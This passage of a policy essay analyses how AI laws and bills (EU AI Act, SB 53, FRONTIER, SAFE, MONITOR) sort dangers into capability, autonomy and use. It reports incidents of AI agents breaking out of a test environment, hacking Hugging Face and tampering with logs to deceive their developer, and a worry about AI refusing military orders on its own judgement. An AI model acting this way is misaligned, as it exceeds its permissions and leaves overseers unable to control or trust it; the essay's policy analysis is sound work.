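Six weeks later, the mood was very different at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes members raising a series of worries. James Walkinshaw feared that federal workers were putting sensitive government data into chatbots. William Timmons asked whether it should be illegal for AI to use a person's likeness in pornographic images. McGuire worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking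 lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. Eli Crane asked whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

Many members were also worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had limited to selected customers because of its hacking ability. Restricting who may use a model mainly guards against misuse. If Crane had Mythos in mind, he based his conclusion about destruction on evidence of capability, but he did not say whether he expected people or machines to cause it. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members he didn't think AI would kill them, but he still wanted the government to fund safety research.

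### Sorting ten statements

The table sorts ten statements from these sessions by the danger they describe. The categories are misuse, unprompted action by a machine, and authority that people give to a machine, as when a bank lets a formula refuse loans.

| Statement | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI could enable many more people to carry out biological attacks | Misuse | A person decides to attack |
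| Klobuchar: scammers could imitate a granddaughter's voice to ask for money | Misuse | The scammer chooses the victim and keeps the money |
| Timmons: AI can put a person's likeness into pornography | Misuse | The harm comes from how somebody uses an image generator |
| Blumenthal: AI could develop a pandemic virus "on its own" | Unprompted action | He removes the human attacker explicitly |
| Russell: a kill switch should stop systems that break into other computers or copy themselves | Unprompted action | The switch responds to the system's conduct, whoever is using it |
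| Graham: a drone might select its own target | Handed-over authority | A military would have to give the drone that choice |
| Turner Lee: people should oversee automated and autonomous decisions | Handed-over authority | An institution has let a system decide |
| McGuire: AI might stop forces from taking lethal action | Unclear | The refusal could come from the maker's rules or the model's own judgement, and it matters only if the military needs the model's cooperation |
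| Mace: AI could hack every system and grid at once | Unclear | She does not say whether anyone gives the order |
| Crane: the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction" | Unclear | He names no cause |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Russell's switch would also stop a system that a criminal had ordered to break into a computer, so the statement is partly about misuse. Other remarks fit none of the categories well. Walkinshaw's federal workers would be careless, but they would not be using AI to hurt anyone. In 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use AI to kill everybody, "intentionally or unintentionally". "Intentionally" suggests misuse, but "unintentionally" is too vague to classify.

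The ten statements illustrate a range and are not a random sample, so the number in each category doesn't show how common that category is in Congress. The three unclear statements all come from members, not witnesses, but this may be weak evidence of who understands AI better. Witnesses arrive with prepared definitions and examples, while Mace was reacting aloud to an answer during a five-minute round of questions.

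When a speaker doesn't make the threat clear, it is also unclear which rule would address it. If Mace was thinking of criminals, restricting access to the strongest hacking models would help. If she meant an AI that attacks power grids unprompted, Congress would also need rules for models that companies test internally and never release. McGuire's worry is even harder to act on, because an AI that never refuses an order would satisfy him but alarm anyone who fears misuse.

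### Do officials feel informed?

Kennedy also asked the 2023 witnesses to assume that many members of Congress "do not understand artificial intelligence". Many local policymakers felt poorly informed about AI and unprepared to make decisions about it, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Respondents expected harm from surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and most supported government oversight. Republican support for regulation rose to a majority between the two surveys.

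The harms these officials expected come mainly from how people and institutions use AI. That is some evidence against the idea that officials want regulation because they imagine self-directed machines, though the survey predates the spread of AI agents and did not test whether officials confuse capability with autonomy.

For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI policy organisation to test what gets state legislators' attention. They emailed more than 7,000 legislators a story about AI, expert information, or basic information about the organisation. Legislators engaged with the stories about as much as with the expert information, and with both more than with the basic information.

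A story about one machine that escaped its supervisors could therefore interest a legislator as much as a technical briefing on supervision. But the researchers measured engagement with emails, not beliefs or votes. A legislator may open a link because the story is vivid and then learn from it exactly what the machine did.

### Is a list of dangers a sign of confusion?

A member of Congress could fairly object that raising several AI dangers together is not evidence of confusing them. AI can help a terrorist, act unprompted and wrongly refuse a loan, so a responsible legislator should worry about all three. Amodei listed several dangers in July 2023 without seeming confused. At the April roundtable, different members each raised a different subject, so the discussion could move from chatbots to extinction without any one person confusing them.

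This objection is largely right. A list of dangers is evidence of conflation only if the speaker uses evidence for one danger to support a claim about another. Blumenthal comes close to doing this in his "on its own" speech, and closer with his two-year deadline for superhuman AI. Timmons does nothing like it in his question about pornography, regardless of what other members said that day.

Wanting one agency to handle many AI dangers isn't a sign of confusing capability with autonomy. Amodei described testing as "a scaffolding" on which regulators could build different tests for misinformation, biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Such an agency could treat each danger separately if its staff knew which test applied to which one.

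The objection is weaker when members describe a danger so loosely that they can agree while meaning different things. In July 2023, Blumenthal celebrated "bipartisan unanimity" on the need for federal guidance, although he had talked about machines acting alone and Hawley had talked mostly about corporate power and foreign labour. Such agreement can last through a hearing but is harder to maintain in a bill, which must specify the systems, companies or acts it covers.

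## What laws and bills restrict: capability, autonomy or use

Hawley and Blumenthal turned their agreement into a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, by including both men's worries. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the dangers it covers include loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries, "scheming behavior", and serious erosion of civil liberties and competition. Under the text on congress.wiki, officials would have to analyse "weaponization potential" and "autonomous decisionmaking" in the same plan. But whether the bill covers a model depends only on whether it took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to train.

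Legislators can select systems by one property to address dangers that come from another. To sort a law's rules into capability, autonomy and use, it helps to ask separately which systems the law covers and what it requires people to do about them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition determines which software the Act covers but imposes no restrictions itself. The level of autonomy can be very low, so a spam filter that sorts messages without anyone's approval can qualify.

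Most of the EU AI Act's original rules depend on use. The Act bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, and lists high-risk uses such as hiring and deciding who is creditworthy. Companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. This requirement restricts autonomy, but it applies to a system because of what the system is used for. A program that ranks applicants for a recruiter and one that rejects applicants automatically both need human oversight, although the Act lets the amount of oversight vary with the system's autonomy. The requirement is not yet in force. An amendment postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

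The EU added the capability rule to its AI Act late. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU "scrambled to modify" the Act to deal with generative models. Providers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" now have extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

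The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, using criteria in an annex. One criterion is the model's performance in capability evaluations, under which the annex lists its "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use, so here a statute does treat autonomy as a kind of capability. The practical effect is probably small, because the annex has many other criteria and an assessor could still score autonomy and capability separately. But an assessor might credit a model with more autonomy simply because it succeeds at longer tasks, as Hammond did when he described METR's figures to Congress.

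### California's SB 53 and the laws that copied it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, passed in September 2025. It too defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", in the copy published by Counsel Stack, and again the phrase restricts nothing. Its definition of catastrophic risk is more informative. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, because a frontier model does one of these things:

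- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that only answers questions could give the first kind of help, while the other two dangers require a system that acts. The list therefore covers both the dangers of a tool and those of an agent. All three count only if they come from a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

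SB 53 is a disclosure law with a capability threshold. It mainly requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It does not limit how far a model may act on its own.

Other states have followed California's approach. An Illinois General Assembly bill repeats California's definition of an AI model word for word. In the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, one clause requires a developer to describe how it tests both whether a model could "be misused" and whether it could "evade the control" of its developer or user.

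The states' definition of an incident is a more serious weakness. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would not have qualified on that ground. Their tampering with logs might have qualified under a separate provision on models that deceive their developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts SB 53's harm requirement with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026 that did not require actual harm.

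### Three federal proposals

By December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models, but none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their shared structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations and the government could block dangerous models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) grew out of the June draft. The version introduced in July has almost the same three-part list of catastrophic risks as SB 53, with cyber weapons added to the first part. It counts loss of control as an incident whether or not anyone is hurt, but does not define the phrase. Officials would have to decide whether a developer has lost control of agents it has not noticed but could switch off.

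The FRONTIER Act counts a model's deception of its developer as an incident unless it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The AI Kill Switch Act has a broader exception, which covers all structured testing. OpenAI designed its July evaluation to elicit hacking, not tampering with logs, so the company would have had difficulty using the FRONTIER Act's exception.

The bill's duties increase with a company's size. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the top tier at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Companies in that tier would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether they control catastrophic risks well enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh them. If the outside body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the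 matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The power to suspend internal use matters because the Hugging Face incident involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

Trahan has since revised the bill without its original Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte. The revision drops a provision in the July text that would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

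Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Altman asked the Senate for a similar system in 2023.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The bill thus addresses capability and autonomy separately.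 Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). If the ban depends on intelligence alone, it would also cover Scientist AI, the highly intelligent system without goals of its own that Bengio and colleagues proposed as a safer alternative to agents.

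| Provision | How it selects systems | What it requires | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: banned practices | By use | Nobody may supply or use AI for them | Use |
| EU: human oversight | By use | A person must be able to override and stop the system | Autonomy |
| EU: duties for the most capable models | By capability, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, security and incident reports | Capability |
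| SB 53: published plans and incident reports | By training compute, above 10²⁶ operations | Disclosure about misuse and loss of control | Capability |
| FRONTIER (July text): emergency orders | By training compute and imminent catastrophic risk | The developer must restrict or suspend the model | Capability |
| MONITOR: licences | By how advanced the model is | Approval before release | Capability |
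| SAFE: limits on growth | Frontier models | Capabilities may grow only so fast | Capability |
| SAFE: levels of oversight | Frontier models | People must supervise to a set degree | Autonomy |
| Sanders's bill | By capability | Nobody may build superintelligence | Capability |

Some rows in the table could be classified differently. An emergency order is partly an autonomy rule because it could shut down a model that had escaped its developer's control, but the Secretary could also issue one against a model that only explained how to make a weapon. SAFE's liability provision is not in the table because it makes somebody pay for harm afterwards and does not restrict capability, autonomy or use.

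### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Several states have legislated on whether an AI system can be a legal person, rather than on its capability, autonomy or use. Idaho ruled this out in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Both laws list AI with animals and parts of the natural environment, so legislators were probably thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rivers legal rights as about autonomous machines.

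Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company officers. It would also make people and companies responsible for the harm their systems cause.

Denying AI legal personhood does not stop a machine from acting alone or make it easier to supervise. It does prevent a company from arguing that its product should bear the blame. Some jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment assigned part of the legal fault to an AI, which suggests that this argument is useful to rule out. The ban on AI serving as a company officer comes closest to an autonomy rule because it stops a company from formally giving a machine an officer's authority, although the company could still follow the machine's advice every time.

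### One model that answers questions and one agent with a bank account

Suppose a large company trains a model with more knowledge of biology and computer security than most specialists have, but the model only answers questions. Meanwhile, a small firm builds a not very capable agent to pay a shop's invoices. The agent has the password to the shop's bank account, which holds $200,000, and it works overnight with nobody approving the payments.

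A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the company's model has a trillion parameters and learned from 50 trillion tokens, its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations (6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³), three times the American threshold. If the agent runs on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned from 2 trillion tokens, that model's training took about 10²³ operations (6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹²), or about a thousandth of the threshold.

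| Provision | The model that answers questions | The payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for the most capable models | Covered | Not covered |
| EU human oversight | Covered only in a high-risk use, such as hiring | Not covered when it pays invoices |
| SB 53 | Covered, mainly for help with weapons | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Covered, mainly for help with weapons | Not covered |
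| MONITOR Act | Needs approval before release | Probably not covered |
| SAFE AI Act | Has to meet safety standards | Probably not covered |
| Ohio's personhood bill | Little effect | The agent could not own the account but could still operate it |
| A rule that a person must approve every payment (invented) | No effect | Covered |

If the agent read a forged invoice and sent $150,000 to a thief, none of the frontier laws in the table would have required anyone to prevent it. The firm that built the agent would have had no duty under them to test it, and the shop would have had no duty to check its payments, although contract law, banking rules and fraud law would still apply. If the shop used the same agent to decide which customers were creditworthy, the EU's oversight duty would cover it once that duty is in force, even though the agent would be no more autonomous than before.

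The hypothetical approval rule would probably have saved the shop's money, but it would not stop a terrorist from asking the first model how to grow a pathogen. That model is already under close human supervision, because the terrorist reads each answer and decides what to do next. A legislature that took the model's capability as evidence of autonomy might respond with off-switches and approval rules, which would barely reduce this danger.

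Many agents in 2026 run on frontier models, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. If the payment agent used the large company's model, that company would have duties under SB 53, but those duties concern catastrophes, and a $150,000 theft is far too small to count as one. A single fault would have to cause thousands of such losses to reach $1 billion. The small firm, which decided to let the agent pay without approval, would still have no duties under the frontier laws.

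This gap is partly deliberate. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on frontier models and left catastrophic risks to Congress, but even that version let states regulate those who deploy and use AI, such as shops.

### Are capability thresholds a good place to start?

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before releasing the model, or even before training it. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the total is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A regulator can do the same calculation and get nearly the same answer.

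Autonomy is much harder to measure at that stage because it depends on what customers do later. Amodei's example in 2023 was Auto-GPT, which turned chatbots into agents without their makers' involvement. Feng and colleagues' certificates would deal with this by assessing each finished agent in its setting, but a regulator would then have an enormous number to assess. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier laboratories and warns that even for them, a requirement to assess models before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

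A high score can also be an early warning of several dangers at once. A model that is good at finding security flaws could help a criminal, and it could also break out of a test by itself, as OpenAI's did. Regulators can justify a closer look without knowing which will happen. METR's reviewers reasoned in a similar way about Anthropic's models. On this view, a capability threshold assumes only that regulators should examine powerful systems first, not that those systems are self-directed.

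The obvious objection is that a compute threshold will never cover a weak system with too much authority, such as the payment agent, even though it can do serious damage. Defenders can reply that one such agent in a shop is very unlikely to kill 50 people, but that is less reassuring when thousands of copies of the same cheap agent share the same flaw. If they emptied 5,000 accounts, the harm would reach $1 billion, yet it still would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 or the July FRONTIER text because no frontier model would be involved.

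Compute is also only a rough guide to capability, and it becomes less reliable over time. Suppose developers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate). A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would need an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10²⁵, by 2029, and would fall below the threshold. The July FRONTIER text directs officials to consider such advances when they review the threshold, but allows them only to raise it. They could therefore exempt companies whose models have become ordinary, but could not lower the threshold to cover small models that have become dangerous.

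A compute threshold still seems a reasonable first filter for catastrophic risks, provided that someone then tests the models above it. For agents with modest abilities but broad permissions, rules would work better if they were based on those permissions and bound the firm that grants them.

### Verbs in statutes

Brookings attributes some of the confusion in AI policy to the verbs legislators choose. It objects to statutes in which tools "make" consequential decisions or perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence". It recommends describing software with verbs such as "detect", "score" and "rank", and reserving "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal effect. A statute or an agency's guidance would name the contractor, the developer of the face-matching software, and the software's training data and match threshold, instead of saying that "AI verifies identity".

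This is good advice for the systems Brookings mostly has in mind. A regulator can't check whether software "sees" an apple, but can measure how often it labels one correctly under stated lighting. The rewording also shows who chose the threshold, and therefore whom to sue.

It fits agents less well. The FRONTIER Act's July text uses human-like wording when it describes a model "evading control" and "using deceptive techniques against its frontier developer". A drafter could replace the second phrase with something like "producing outputs or altering records in a way that causes the developer's monitoring to register false information". That would be more precise and easier to test, but it would describe the same autonomous behaviour, so the human-like phrase doesn't exaggerate the system's autonomy.

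The wording also leaves responsibility with the company. A model is the subject of the verb in the definition, but developers have all the duties to publish, report and submit to audits. Brookings notes that many state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor. It also makes a stronger claim, that human-like terms lead policymakers to imagine more independence than a system has. This is plausible, but Brookings does not trace any particular provision to such a mistake, and Hou and colleagues' experiment found that similar wording had little effect on the public's opinions.

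### Did confusion produce any of these provisions?

The public record contains no clear case of a bill's sponsor inferring from an AI system's power that it acts alone, and then writing a rule on that basis. Such a case would be the best evidence that confusing capability with autonomy affects legislation. The record does show what legislators were reacting to, and when.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in AI policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. The Great American AI Act followed in early June, with rules mainly for models above a compute threshold. Regulating capability is a natural response to news about capability, so the bill need not reflect any confusion between capability and autonomy.

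The dates don't support crediting the Hugging Face incident with all the loss-of-control provisions in the autumn's proposals, even though the proposals came after it. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, but the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts its discussion draft seven weeks earlier. The drafters most likely copied the bill's provision on deceptive models from SB 53, which California passed ten months before the break-in. The provision was missing from the June draft and present in July, but its wording closely follows the California law.

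Representative Suhas Subramanyam provides a more convincing link between the incident and a policy demand. He co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July, and by late August he wanted to add language on containing models because of the incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He appears to have understood the incident correctly, since the agents had got out of their test environment and containment is a sensible thing to ask for.

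The SAFE AI Act's sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the same text. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complains about companies whose models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, wants the makers of "the most powerful AI systems" to show that they have done the necessary work before wide use. Jacobs is describing autonomy and Maloy capability, and the bill covers both.

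Schiff's case for the MONITOR Act comes closest to a mismatch between the danger described and the rule proposed. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) warns of developers who "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents" and calls it "science fiction come to life". Less than three months later he introduced the bill, whose central requirement is approval before release. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promises oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development, as if the two were the same. A licence required only for release would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

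That does not prove that Schiff confused capability with autonomy. Licensing is a familiar way to regulate dangerous products, and he also praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, who could have noticed the agents' behaviour. A coalition of advocacy groups made a similar but more careful argument in a September letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026). The groups cited the summer's escaped agents as a reason to examine models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". Their demand fits the event because it covers internal deployment.

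California's law on the names of driver-assistance systems has the best-documented connection to public confusion. Its supporters cited a survey of confused drivers, and no comparable evidence exists for any of the frontier AI bills.

### Who decides, and about what?

In late November 2026, a dispute arose over whether people should ever let AI make important decisions for society. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman both supported keeping humans in charge. Anthropic responded that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

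Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

His distinction is real, and neither capability nor the amount of supervision captures it. A driverless taxi constantly makes life-critical decisions without human approval, but its passenger chooses the destination and a city can ban it. An AI that set a country's transport budget might need a minister to approve every page and still have more influence over how people live. The two systems differ in the authority people give them and whether people can take it back. Someone who hears "life-critical decisions" and thinks of an AI government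 has confused two kinds of authority. This is a different mistake from thinking that a clever system must have a will of its own.

But many decisions fall between driving and governing. A program that assesses one prisoner for parole is completing a task. If every parole board in a country follows its recommendations, the program is in effect setting the country's parole policy, although each board only asked for help with a case. Amodei's distinction doesn't specify when completing tasks becomes setting policy.

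On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office justifies this by warning that a tipping point may be near, after which AI improves itself without human direction. This fear concerns both autonomy and capability, and it is coherent, because each round of unsupervised research would produce an AI that is better at research.

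Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Only human oversight is clearly an autonomy rule, and as with the AP-NORC poll, almost anyone can agree to "human control" without agreeing on what it requires. One government could sign the compact and let a formula decide who gets parole, arguing that a minister can always switch it off, while another could sign and require a judge to read every file. For AI research, the closest provision in an American bill is SAFE's power to specify "levels of meaningful human oversight", which officials would also have to work out later.
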